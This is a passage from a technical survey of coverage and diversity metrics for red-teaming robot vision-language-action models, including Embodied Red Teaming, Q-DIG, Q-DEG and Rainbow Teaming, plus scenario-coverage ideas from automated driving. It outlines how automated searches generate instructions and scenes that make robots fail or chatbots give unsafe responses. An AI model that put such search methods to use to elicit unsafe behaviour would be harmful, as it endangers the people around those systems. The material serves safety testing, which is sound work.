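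### The kitchen suites again

The kitchen example uses no neural network, but it shows what these scores can miss even when the similarity measure is reasonable. Here, the similarity of two test cases is the share of the four factors on which they agree. The table compares the two 16-test suites from the earlier sections with the full list. Distances are measured in number of factors, as before.

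| Suite | Coverage of the 96 cells | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tests, plain wording, nobody present | 17% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 16 tests that cover every pair | 17% | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| All 96 combinations | 100% | 2.7 | 8.0 |

Both diversity scores correctly rank the second suite above the first, while coverage of the 96 cells does not. But the scores barely distinguish the second suite from the full list, even though only the full list includes bleach on the tray with a child present.

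When similarity is a dot product of feature vectors, as it is here, Friedman and Dieng show that the Vendi score can be computed from the features' covariance matrix. In the kitchen example, the features are single values such as "bleach", "tray" and "child", and the matrix records only how often each value occurs and how often each pair occurs together. Two suites with the same pair frequencies therefore get the same score, even if only one contains the hazardous triple. The limit is less strict for real embeddings because a neural network can encode some combinations of words as separate features, but those may not include the hazardous combinations.

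The repeated runs that a VLA needs also complicate diversity scores, because each repeat counts as a duplicate. For two completely dissimilar test cases, the Vendi score is 2 with 50 runs of each, but 1.4 with 90 runs of one and 10 of the other. Adding a run can lower diversity but never coverage, so it makes more sense to compute diversity on distinct test cases.

### Embodied Red Teaming

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) made early use of these measures on robots in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*. They looked for instructions that describe a task the robot can do, but in words that make it fail. GPT-4o received a picture of the scene and a short task label, such as "turn_off_light", and wrote five sets of instructions. The software embedded the instructions with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and kept the most diverse set. The robot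 then tried those instructions in simulation. In the version with refinement, the software added the instructions the robot failed to the prompt as examples for another round.

The method was good at producing failures. The robot model 3D-Diffuser succeeded about 90% of the time on the original instructions of CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, and 53% of the time on the generated ones. On the RLBench benchmark, its success rate fell from 79% to 3% without any refinement. Karnik and colleagues suspect that this drop was so large because RLBench's own instructions follow templates, so the model had learned from very uniform language. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76% to 31%.

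The comparison does not show whether selecting instructions for embedding diversity contributed much to the failures. The generated instructions were about as diverse as the benchmark's own instructions and a language model's rephrasings of them, whether measured with CLIP or with BERT, a text-only model. The team expected this, since all the instructions describe the same tasks. Only BLEU diversity was clearly higher. Embedding diversity, which the software used to choose its instructions, therefore barely distinguished them from an ordinary benchmark.

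There is also a problem with the printed formula. For a set of N instructions it reads

Div = 1/(2N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The text calls this an average cosine distance, but the formula adds up similarities. Ten identical instructions would score 5 and ten completely dissimilar ones 0.5, so a program that maximised the score would pick the most repetitive set. The scores in the results are 1 minus the average similarity, so the formula probably contains a notation error, but anyone implementing the method from the paper needs to correct it.

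### What newer searches use

Some methods still select by average distance. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, also choose among five candidate sets, but they embed whole sentences with the Sentence-BERT network and add an archive of instruction styles. Their comparison with Embodied Red Teaming and simple rephrasing reversed the earlier pattern. The new method had higher embedding diversity, while all three had BLEU diversity between 0.93 and 0.96. Despite these similar BLEU scores, the methods' coverage of eight instruction styles ranged from about a third to 97%. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies this kind of search to scenes.

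Other searches train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which tends to make it repeat a few successful attacks. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) designed their training to keep the attacks varied. The resulting instructions lowered the average success rate of the VLAs they tested from 93% to 6%.

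*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which attacked chatbots, found that a reward for diversity has to be more than an average. Earlier methods rewarded an attacker for writing instructions with a low average similarity to all its previous ones. Suppose the history holds 1,000 instructions and the attacker writes a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1, so its average distance is 0.9. If the attacker then repeats that instruction exactly, the average distance is still 0.899, and the reward barely falls. *DiveR-CT* compares each new instruction only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With one neighbour, the repeat would have a distance of zero.

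### Text, image or the robot's own activations

A text embedding represents the instruction but not the scene. "Put the bleach on the tray" has the same text vector whether or not a child is sitting beside the tray. An image embedding can distinguish the two scenes, but a new tablecloth may change the vector more than a small child at the edge of the picture.

*TreeTeaming* (2026), which tests vision-language models, joins the CLIP vectors of text and image end to end. If each vector has length 1, the similarity of two joined vectors is the average of their text similarity and their image similarity. The instruction and the scene therefore contribute separately, although the hazard often lies in their combination. Multiplying the two similarities would be one way to account for this.

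Even among text networks, the choice of network affects what diversity measures can detect. When Su and colleagues used a network that represents writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic. Results also varied among networks meant to represent meaning. With one, average pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly they were represented. With another, it was reasonable at both, and with a third, it was good only at detecting evenness.

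The robot's own activations are a third candidate. They can be more relevant to its failures than any general-purpose embedding, because the robot may respond differently to instructions with the same meaning. Karnik and colleagues found that OpenVLA succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar obtained useful predictions from a detector of unusual inputs made for the particular robot policy. Across twelve changed conditions, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by less than 19 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to find the worst conditions but not to certify a robot, and the experiments changed the images, not the instructions.

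Activations are less useful when the robot mostly ignores the language. Zhan, Chen and colleagues report in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* that a VLA's visual input can overwhelm its instructions. Srikanth and colleagues had to drop some benchmark tasks because the robots solved them from the images alone. If a robot's activations are practically the same for "hand the knife to the adult" and "hand the knife to the child", it will probably do the same thing for both. A diversity measure based on its activations would then count the two tests as duplicates, which accurately describes the robot but misses that handing a knife to a child is more dangerous.

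Researchers can also train a text embedding on behaviour. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) trains a model to turn instructions into movements, and the model's instruction vectors reflect what those movements require. Such an embedding may place instructions close together when they require similar movements but differ in hazard, such as handing a knife to an adult and handing one to a child.

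### One word apart

Safety often depends on a single word, and BLEU handles one-word changes erratically. Swapping "adult" for "child" at the end of the knife instruction gave a diversity of 0.24. "Put the bleach on the tray" and "put the bread on the tray" also differ by one word, but because it is in the middle, they share no four-word sequence. Their BLEU is therefore zero and their diversity is 1, unless the software applies smoothing. A harmless paraphrase of the first knife instruction, "give the grown-up that blade", also gets a diversity of 1. Because one changed word can have this effect in a short command, BLEU diversity easily gets close to its maximum, which may partly explain why it was nearly the same for all three methods in the comparison by Srikanth and colleagues.

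There seems to be no published test of how embeddings handle "adult" and "child" in robot commands. The nearest evidence concerns other small changes in wording. Wanna and colleagues cite studies in which embedding-based measures often had trouble with opposites and word order, and another in which vision-language models had serious trouble with negation. Many spatial instructions depend on these features. "Left" and "right" are opposites, and "move the kettle away from the baby's cup" has the same words as "move the baby's cup away from the kettle". These studies suggest that an embedding could place a safe command and a dangerous one close together, but they don't measure how often this happens with household instructions.

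Further training on robot data is unlikely to help much. Fewer than 1% of the commands in the datasets that Wanna and colleagues studied contain a negation. RT-1's instructions use 49 words, which don't include "not" or any word for a person. A VLA learns about people and negation from its earlier training on web text, but RT-1's instructions don't train it to act on either.

Selecting for diversity can even exclude pairs of instructions that differ only in a detail that matters for safety. To find out whether a robot distinguishes adults from children, testers need both knife instructions in the same suite, with everything else unchanged. If the two vectors are close, the pair lowers the average distance within its set, and a best-of-five selection will tend to pick a set with five ways of saying "adult" instead. Testers who want such pairs have to add them by hand or protect them from the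 selection.

### No list and no denominator

The main argument for diversity measures is that they don't require a list drawn up in advance. Friedman and Dieng stress that the Vendi score needs only the tests and a similarity function, with no reference dataset or labels. Zhao and colleagues make a related complaint that search methods with archives need categories designed by human experts. The kitchen list has no cell for a cat, but an instruction about the cat still gets a vector and can raise the diversity score. The same is true of unexpected phrasings, which a list of hazard types would usually leave out.

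This helps testers choose which of several candidate tests to run next, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop. The Vendi score's maximum is the number of tests, so a score of 5.3 out of 10 means that the tests overlap, not that they cover about half of the possible hazards. Testers also cannot tell from an embedding that nobody has written an instruction about the cat.

Diversity and coverage can be closely related, as in the kitchen example. If similarity is 1 for test cases in the same cell and 0 for all others, and there is one test per cell, the Vendi score equals the number of cells reached: 16 for each of the small suites and 96 for the full list. Dividing by 96 gives coverage. Calculating the diversity score doesn't require the length of the list, but the judgement about which test cases are alike is now part of the similarity function.

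Testers could measure coverage against a large sample of real commands and the scenes in which people gave them. They would choose a maximum distance in the embedding space and calculate the share of the sample that has a test within that distance. Friedman and Dieng describe similar measures that compare the output of image generators with a reference set. For a robot, the result would depend on how well the sample represents real use, on the chosen distance and on the embedding. If the embedding places "adult" and "child" close together, a test with an adult would count as covering the same command with a child.

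## Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

Coverage and diversity scores can guide the search for new tests as well as grade a finished test suite. Two kinds of search that use scores this way come from evolutionary computation, in which software randomly changes stored candidates and keeps the promising results. Novelty search favours candidates that differ from earlier ones. Quality-diversity search divides the possibilities into cells and keeps the best candidate it finds for each. Robotics researchers now use quality-diversity search to red-team VLAs, and the share of cells it fills is another measure of coverage.

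### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in two mazes with dead ends. A conventional search, which selected controllers by how close they brought the robot to the goal, got stuck in dead ends near it and solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search selected controllers by how far the robot ended up from where earlier controllers had left it, regardless of the goal, and solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs.

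Novelty search scores each candidate by ρ, its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, and makes altered copies of high-scoring candidates. A candidate whose ρ exceeds a fixed threshold also enters a permanent archive, which makes the search less likely to return to places it has already visited. The easy ways to reach new places soon run out, and after that only controllers that steer better score well.

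A red-teaming search can get stuck repeating one successful attack, and rewarding novelty helps it try others.

Novelty search does worse when nothing limits how candidates can differ. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that every stopping point in the open space outside counted as new. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the conventional search's 2. The range of possible instructions is also unlimited, so a search for novel ones could easily end up producing gibberish. Comparing the robot's actions instead of the instructions' wording gives some protection, because an arm's limited reach restricts how much its actions can differ.

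The results also depend on which candidates the software treats as the same. In one experiment, Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and merged all the stopping points within each square. With only 16 squares, the search needed about three times as many attempts but still solved the maze. In another, they merged all points at the same distance from the goal, even those in different parts of the maze, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. For a kitchen robot, merging mug positions a few centimetres apart is probably harmless, but merging "adult" and "child" into "person present" could hide the most important hazards.

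### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no notion of how good a candidate is. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that does. The user chooses a quality score and a few features of interest, and divides each feature into intervals to make a grid. The software then does the following:

1. It generates some random candidates, runs them, and puts each into the cell that matches its features.
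2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate stored there.
3. It runs the copy, measures its features and quality, and finds its cell.
4. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy has a higher quality score than the current occupant, which it discards.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the time or money runs out.

In red teaming, a test case's quality usually means how often it makes the robot fail, so each cell of the archive ends up with the test case that has the highest failure rate found for that cell. Searching all the cells at once helps because a good test case for one cell often descends from test cases in others.

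The kitchen grid from the earlier sections doesn't need such an algorithm, because testers can write a test for any of its 96 cells. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary in such cases. It is useful when a test's cell depends on something that only a run reveals. Suppose the kitchen testers sort their runs into 15 cells by where the object ends up (counter, stove, sink, tray or floor) and by the arm's top speed (slow, medium or fast). They can't directly specify a run that ends with the kettle on the floor after a fast movement, so they have to search for an instruction and a scene that lead to one.

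### Archive coverage and the quality-diversity score

Archive coverage is the share of possible cells that the search has filled:

C = (cells filled) / (cells that at least one candidate could fill)

The denominator, the number of cells that can be filled, is usually unknown. Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty either because no candidate belongs in it or because the search has failed to find one that does. In the kitchen, the robot may be mechanically unable to move fast while reaching into the sink, or the testers may not have found the instruction that makes it do so. The empty cell looks the same in both cases, but only the mechanical limit would be reassuring.

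Mouret and Clune did not know how many cells could be filled in their experiments, so they used the number filled by any run of any method as the denominator. For the experiment with the largest grid, they pooled 80 runs of four methods. Suppose two searches in the kitchen fill six and eight of the 15 cells, and ten between them. Their coverage is 60% and 80%. If a third search then fills two new cells, these figures drop to 50% and 67%, although the first two searches still fill the same cells. This method is fine for ranking searches within one experiment, but it leaves out any cell that every search misses. Dividing by all 15 cells gives 40% and 53%, which are safe lower limits but may be unfairly low because some cells may be impossible to fill.

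A coverage figure for an archive also needs a simple baseline for comparison. In the same experiment, random sampling filled more cells than a variant of novelty search that also rewards quality, but fewer than MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary.

Coverage ignores how good the stored candidates are. The quality-diversity score, which Pugh and colleagues (2016) use to compare algorithms in *Quality Diversity*, takes this into account by adding up the quality of the best candidate in each filled cell:

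QD = Σ q(best candidate in the cell), over all filled cells

If q is the robot's failure rate, an archive with six cells at 0.8 and one with twelve cells at 0.4 both score 4.8. Testers therefore need to see coverage alongside the score. A low score can come from an incomplete search or from a robot that rarely fails, so the score is only useful for comparing searches on the same robot and the same grid.

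A full archive can still lack the result the testers wanted. In one set of experiments, Pugh and colleagues sorted maze runs by the direction the robot mostly faced during each fifth of the run. Four directions and five periods give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a search could fill them all without the robot reaching the goal. The kitchen archive could likewise be full of harmless runs at every speed and location. Pugh and colleagues chose these features deliberately, because the features that interest people are often unrelated to quality. They also state that the approach treats all parts of the grid as equally important, so the score, like a plain count of cells, is not weighted by real use.

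### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) brought quality-diversity search to the red teaming of chatbots. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell. Another compares the chatbot's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe response. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in each archive produced unsafe responses.

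The software chooses a cell before it writes the prompt, then stores the prompt there without using a classifier to check that it belongs. Samvelyan and colleagues did this because classifiers make mistakes, and because choosing the cell first stops the search from neglecting whole categories. As a result, however, archive coverage mainly records which cells the software targeted.

### Q-DIG and its eight styles

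Srikanth and colleagues adapted Rainbow Teaming to robots with Q-DIG, short for Quality Diversity for Diverse Instruction Generation. Q-DIG takes a task that the robot can do and looks for other ways of asking for it that make the robot unreliable. Its archive has eight cells, one for each style of instruction:

- step-by-step instructions
- uncommon vocabulary
- a tone suited to a human listener
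- vague adverbs such as "carefully"
- unnecessary detail about how to move
- wordy reformulation
- casual speech
- references to senses the robot may lack

Each round starts from a stored instruction, at first the original one. GPT-4o receives this instruction, a picture of the scene and a target style, and writes five sets of ten new instructions. The robot tries each instruction in the most diverse set several times in simulation. GPT-4o then classifies the actual style of each instruction, a check that Rainbow Teaming omits. The instruction enters the cell for that style if the cell is empty or the instruction has a higher quality score than the one already there.

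The quality score is

J = p(1 − p)

where p is the share of runs in which the robot succeeds. J peaks at 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time, and it is zero when the robot always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose it to discourage instructions so strange that no robot could be expected to follow them.

On their project page, Srikanth and colleagues list four of the instructions for pushing a Coke can. Given "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 simulated runs, so J was 0.24, close to the maximum. A real robot failed all ten times, which would make J zero. Another instruction, which split the push into five small steps, succeeded in all ten runs, both in simulation and on the real robot. Under Q-DIG's rules, such an instruction can still occupy a cell if the search finds nothing better, so a filled cell does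 not always contain a failure.

### What 97% coverage measures

Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with Embodied Red Teaming and with simple rephrasing by a language model, on the LIBERO benchmark and SimplerEnv, another simulator. They also used each method's instructions to train OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, then tested it on instructions that were not in its training data.

| | Rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
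|---|---|---|---|
| Archive coverage, LIBERO | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Archive coverage, SimplerEnv | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| BLEU diversity, LIBERO | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| BLEU diversity, SimplerEnv | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Success after training, LIBERO | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| Success after training, SimplerEnv | 60.5% | 54.3% | 52.2% |

The coverage comparison favours Q-DIG because only Q-DIG prompts for each of the eight styles by name. GPT-4o both writes Q-DIG's instructions and sorts them into styles, so if it misinterprets a style, it will probably do so at both steps, and the cell will still count as filled.

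The other methods' low scores are still informative, because ten instructions assigned at random to eight styles would cover about six of them on average, and rephrasing covered only about three. Five of the eight styles come from the earlier work on Embodied Red Teaming, so Srikanth and colleagues did not choose the list solely to suit their own method.

Higher coverage did not reliably make the instructions more useful for training. Without this training, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 76.9% of the time on LIBERO and 37.0% on SimplerEnv. Embodied Red Teaming helped it most on LIBERO, despite having the lowest coverage. Rephrasing helped it most on SimplerEnv but greatly reduced its success on LIBERO. Q-DIG comes first on SimplerEnv if we exclude a drawer-opening task that the original robot did poorly on, with 63.6% against 61.5% for rephrasing. The other two VLAs gave mixed results on LIBERO, where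 π0.5 gained about equally from all three methods and GR00T N1.6 gained most from Q-DIG.

One result suggests that the eight styles leave out something that makes Embodied Red Teaming's instructions hard. Q-DIG's instructions covered nearly all eight styles, but training on them raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on unseen Embodied Red Teaming instructions only from 66.2% to 66.9%. Training on Embodied Red Teaming's instructions raised its success on unseen Q-DIG instructions from 63.9% to 76.4%.

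Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people to rank instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank, 1.67 out of 3, compared with 2.10 for rephrasing and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming. But when people rated the instructions on a seven-point scale, the difference between Q-DIG and rephrasing was not significant. Sounding human is also a weak proxy for the use distribution, since a sentence can sound natural even if people would hardly ever say it to a robot.

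### Q-DEG and its grid of activations

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, presents Q-DEG, which keeps the instruction fixed and varies the scene. It changes 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the background and of reflections. Some settings would make the instruction's description of the scene false. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a new scene puts the two far apart, the software moves them just enough to make the description true again.

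Q-DEG's cells come from the robot's activations. The robot attempts the task four times in each scene, and at the start of each attempt the software records the activity just before the network's output layer. The average over the four attempts is a vector of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the VLA. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces the vector to two numbers. The software divides the resulting plane into 100 × 100 cells.

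A scene's quality is its failure rate over the four attempts, or zero if all four fail. The search's objective is the quality-diversity score, which is the sum of the highest failure rate in each filled cell. The search proposes new scenes with CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually shifts the distribution towards those that did well. A scene does well if it has a high failure rate for its cell or falls in a cell where the search has found few failures.

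The team excludes scenes where the robot always fails because they want successful attempts for training. With only four attempts per scene, this rule also excludes many scenes where the robot sometimes succeeds. If the robot fails 90% of the time in a scene, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four attempts fail and the scene scores zero.

The two directions captured about half of the variation in activations among scenes close to the default ones, so scenes in the same cell can still differ a lot in the other half of that variation. The analysis also favours large differences, whether or not they matter for safety. For example, a change in lighting might spread scenes across the grid, while moving a cup slightly might cause a collision but leave the scenes in one cell.

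### The comparison over 3,200 runs

The team gave each method 3,200 simulation runs. At four runs per scene, that is 800 scenes, which could fill at most 8% of 10,000 cells but, in principle, all 400 cells of a 20 × 20 grid. The team sensibly did not report archive coverage, which would mostly reflect how finely they had divided the plane.

The team instead counted the scenes in which the robot failed some but not all of its four attempts, and measured how much the scenes differed in appearance. It measured this with DINOv2, an image network that the search does not use. This avoids the circularity of Q-DIG's coverage score, but the team averaged the distances over all pairs, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

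Q-DEG had two main baselines. One drew random scenes close to the default ones, and the other used CMA-ES to look for failures without rewarding diversity. All three methods found hundreds of scenes with mixed results, and Q-DEG's looked the most varied for every VLA. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for two of the VLAs, but its scenes tended to cluster around a few settings. For π0.5, the most robust of the three VLAs, Q-DEG found more than either baseline.

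The team then trained each VLA on its successful attempts in the scenes from each method and tested the results on scenes held back from all three. These are the success rates for π0.5:

| Test scenes | No extra training | Trained on random scenes | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default LIBERO tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Random scenes | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
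| CMA-ES scenes | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| Q-DEG scenes | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Training on Q-DEG's scenes gave all three VLAs their highest average success rate. OpenVLA-OFT reached 79.2%, against 70.1% with the next best method, but π0-FAST, a variant of π0, gained only four points over the untrained robot. π0.5 more than doubled its success on Q-DEG's own kind of scene but gained only three points on scenes from CMA-ES, so a varied set of scenes had again left out part of what another search could find.

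The averages also give the default tasks and each set of difficult scenes equal weight, which is unlikely to match real use. Training on Q-DEG's scenes lowered π0.5's success rate on the default tasks by about three points. If more than roughly 87% of its work resembled those tasks, and the rest were split evenly among the three difficult sets, π0.5 would succeed more often without the extra training. The difficult scenes can't be used to estimate realistic weights, because a search for failures finds them far more often than they occur in real use.

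The team also tried sampling scenes evenly across the whole permitted range of each number. The scenes were varied, but in most of them the robots failed every attempt. Out of 800 scenes, none had mixed results for π0-FAST, about 29 did for OpenVLA-OFT and about 179 did for π0.5. Scenes where every attempt fails are of little use for Q-DEG's kind of training, which needs successful attempts to imitate. They are quite informative for a safety tester because they show that the weaker robots fail across much of the permitted range, which an archive that leaves out scenes with four failures cannot show.

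### Who chooses the cells

What an archive can show depends on the features chosen for it. Samvelyan and colleagues note that the features determine the size of the archive and the kinds of diversity the search will favour. Mouret and Clune consider it a drawback that MAP-Elites cannot add new types of cell during a search. Q-DIG's coverage figure cannot show that it has never tried a negation or a spelling mistake, however long the search runs, because neither has a cell.

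Some researchers have tried to reduce the human judgement involved. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to teach robots new skills. It identifies the main difficulty as choosing the success condition, quality score and features, which normally requires an expert. Its method samples many quality scores and features instead of having an expert choose them. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are, instead of using a grid. Testers therefore don't need to name attack styles in advance, but they also have no list of cells against which to measure coverage.

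Q-DEG's cells still depend on human choices, though they look more objective because they come from the robot. People chose the 25 numbers to vary, the layer to record, the number of directions to keep and the size of the grid. Varying the 25 numbers cannot add a person to the scene.

### Task failure and harm

Q-DIG and Q-DEG both measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether it causes harm, and their quality scores would discard some of the worst hazards. If somebody tells the robot to put the bleach on the child's tray and it does so every time, p is 1 and J is 0, and Q-DIG would replace that instruction with any wording of the same style that sometimes confused the robot. Q-DEG would also score the scene at zero, because its failure rate is zero. A search for hazards should give its highest score to cases that cause harm every time, but replacing the task check with a check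 for harm would not achieve this. If p became the share of runs without harm, an instruction that always caused harm would still get a J of 0, and Q-DEG would set the score of a scene with four harmful runs out of four to zero.

Each system also varies only half of a test case, the instruction in Q-DIG and the scene in Q-DEG, although the hazard often lies in their combination. Combining the two archives would be a simple way to search both, but Q-DIG's eight styles and Q-DEG's 10,000 scene cells make 80,000 combinations. Four runs of each would total 320,000, a hundred times as many as in Q-DEG's comparison. Srikanth and colleagues could run only 3 to 12 rounds of Q-DIG alone, and they suggest using a learned model to predict the results of some runs. Kanwal and colleagues already use such predictions to choose which scenes to run, but they also predict only task failure.

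## Coverage notions from automated-vehicle testing

Engineers who test automated cars also face more situations than anyone can list, but they have two advantages over testers of household robots. They have large recordings of ordinary traffic, and they can exclude many conditions in advance by stating where and when a car may drive itself. Both have helped them develop coverage measures, some of which researchers have since tried on robots.

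### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated car is the stated set of conditions under which it should work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes restricting the ODD as the most common way to limit what a highly automated car may encounter. An ODD also gives coverage a denominator that does not depend on the test suite. However, Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely, so its boundaries are vague. If a car designed for light rain fails in the spray behind a lorry, people could disagree about whether it was still inside its ODD.

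Within an ODD, engineers describe scenarios, which are short stretches of driving that include the road, the other vehicles and what they do over time. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds a range for each parameter, for example a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 15 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that engineers can run it as a test.

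As with the kitchen factors, the combinations soon become too numerous to test. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* adds that everyone involved has to accept the coverage criterion that replaces exhaustive testing.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that can happen even when no part has broken. For example, glare can make a camera system miss a pedestrian. The bleach hazard in the kitchen example is the same kind.

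The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, and area 3 by looking for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Under the standard, the remaining risk must be acceptably small, but neither area has to be empty.

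In the kitchen, bleach on the tray with a child present belongs to area 2, because the testers have a cell for it and know that it is dangerous. A cat under the robot's wheels stays in area 3 until somebody thinks of it. Coverage of the 96 cells measures how much of areas 1 and 2 the testers have tested, so it can reach 100% however large area 3 is.

### Four metrics for recorded traffic

Test scenarios for cars often come from recordings of real traffic. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether the scenarios in such a collection cover the relevant aspects of the ODD, and whether they cover those of the driving data they came from.

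Their metric for the ODD uses categories and tags. Each scenario belongs to a category, such as "cut-in", and has tags for details, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and there are a tags and b categories, then

tag coverage(n) = 1/(n · a · b) · Σ min(n, N(L, C)), summed over all tags and categories

The number n is how many examples of each pairing the engineers want. Examples beyond n do not raise the result, so thousands of ordinary scenarios cannot make up for a missing rare one. With n = 1, the formula gives the share of pairings that occur at least once.

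The other three metrics concern the driving data. If M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t, and the recording has |T| moments, then

time coverage(n) = 1/(n · |T|) · Σ min(n, M(t)), summed over all moments

With n = 1, this is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users that appear in at least one scenario:

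actor coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here A is the set of relevant road users, for example everyone who came within 50 metres, and B is the set of those who play a part in some scenario. The last metric adds time. For each road user a in A, it takes the share of that user's relevant moments Tₐ in which the user is part of a scenario, and then averages over all users:

actor-over-time coverage = 1/|A| · Σₐ (1/|Tₐ|) · Σₜ min(1, K(a, t))

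where K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include a at moment t.

### When the metrics reach 100%

De Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car, and their software found some 237,000 scenarios in ten categories.

Tag coverage with 18 tags was 100% even when every pairing had to occur at least ten times. The rarest of the 180 pairings occurs 12 times in the data, so coverage starts to fall when 13 occurrences are required. Based on the published counts, it is still about 97% when 100 are required. But the tags describe only the type, position, speed and movement of nearby vehicles. If the ODD included rain and the recordings did not, adding a tag for rain would lower coverage to 18/19, or about 95%.

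Time coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything that matched a category. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing the whole list with "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would also give 100%, but de Gelder and colleagues note that this would miss important information. False detections can also inflate the figure.

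Actor coverage reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It was much lower when the team included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind, because few of the ten categories involve them. Adding categories would raise actor coverage, but rare categories add pairings with few examples, which lowers tag coverage. The team therefore expects high coverage of both the ODD and the driving data to be difficult to achieve, and leaves the choice of adequate values to future work.

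It also leaves open how to measure completeness, meaning whether details are missing from the data. If the drone's camera failed to detect a motorcycle, actor coverage could still be 100%, because the metric is computed only from the recordings and the motorcycle would be absent from both the numerator and the denominator. Another open problem is how well the ODD matches the conditions a car actually meets.

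Testers of household robots could adapt time coverage by measuring the share of commands in a robot's log that fit a category on their list. If 300 of 1,000 commands fit no category, coverage is 70%, and reading those 300 would show the testers what to add. The log has to come from real use, and the categories have to be narrow, because one as broad as "moves an object" could cover every command.

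### The coupon collector's problem

Engineers who build a list of scenario types from recordings need to know when to stop recording. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers a collector has to buy to get every player. Each recorded scenario is a sticker and each scenario type is a player. If there are N types with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the expected number of recorded scenarios needed to see them all is

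E = ∫ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

where the product runs over all N types. The formula requires a full list of types, which is exactly what the engineers don't have. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p_new and scale down the others to make room for it. They then simulate how many scenarios it takes to see every type, including the new one, with a chosen probability τ. If the engineers have recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, they can stop.

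For a motorway example with 45 known types, the simulations gave these numbers:

| Probability of the undiscovered type | Scenarios needed, τ = 95% | Scenarios needed, τ = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 46,561 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 512,982 |

With 15 known types instead of 45, the first number is 2,991, almost the same. When the undiscovered type is much rarer than the rest, nearly all the effort goes into waiting for it, and a short formula is enough:

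S ≈ ln(1/(1 − τ)) / p_new

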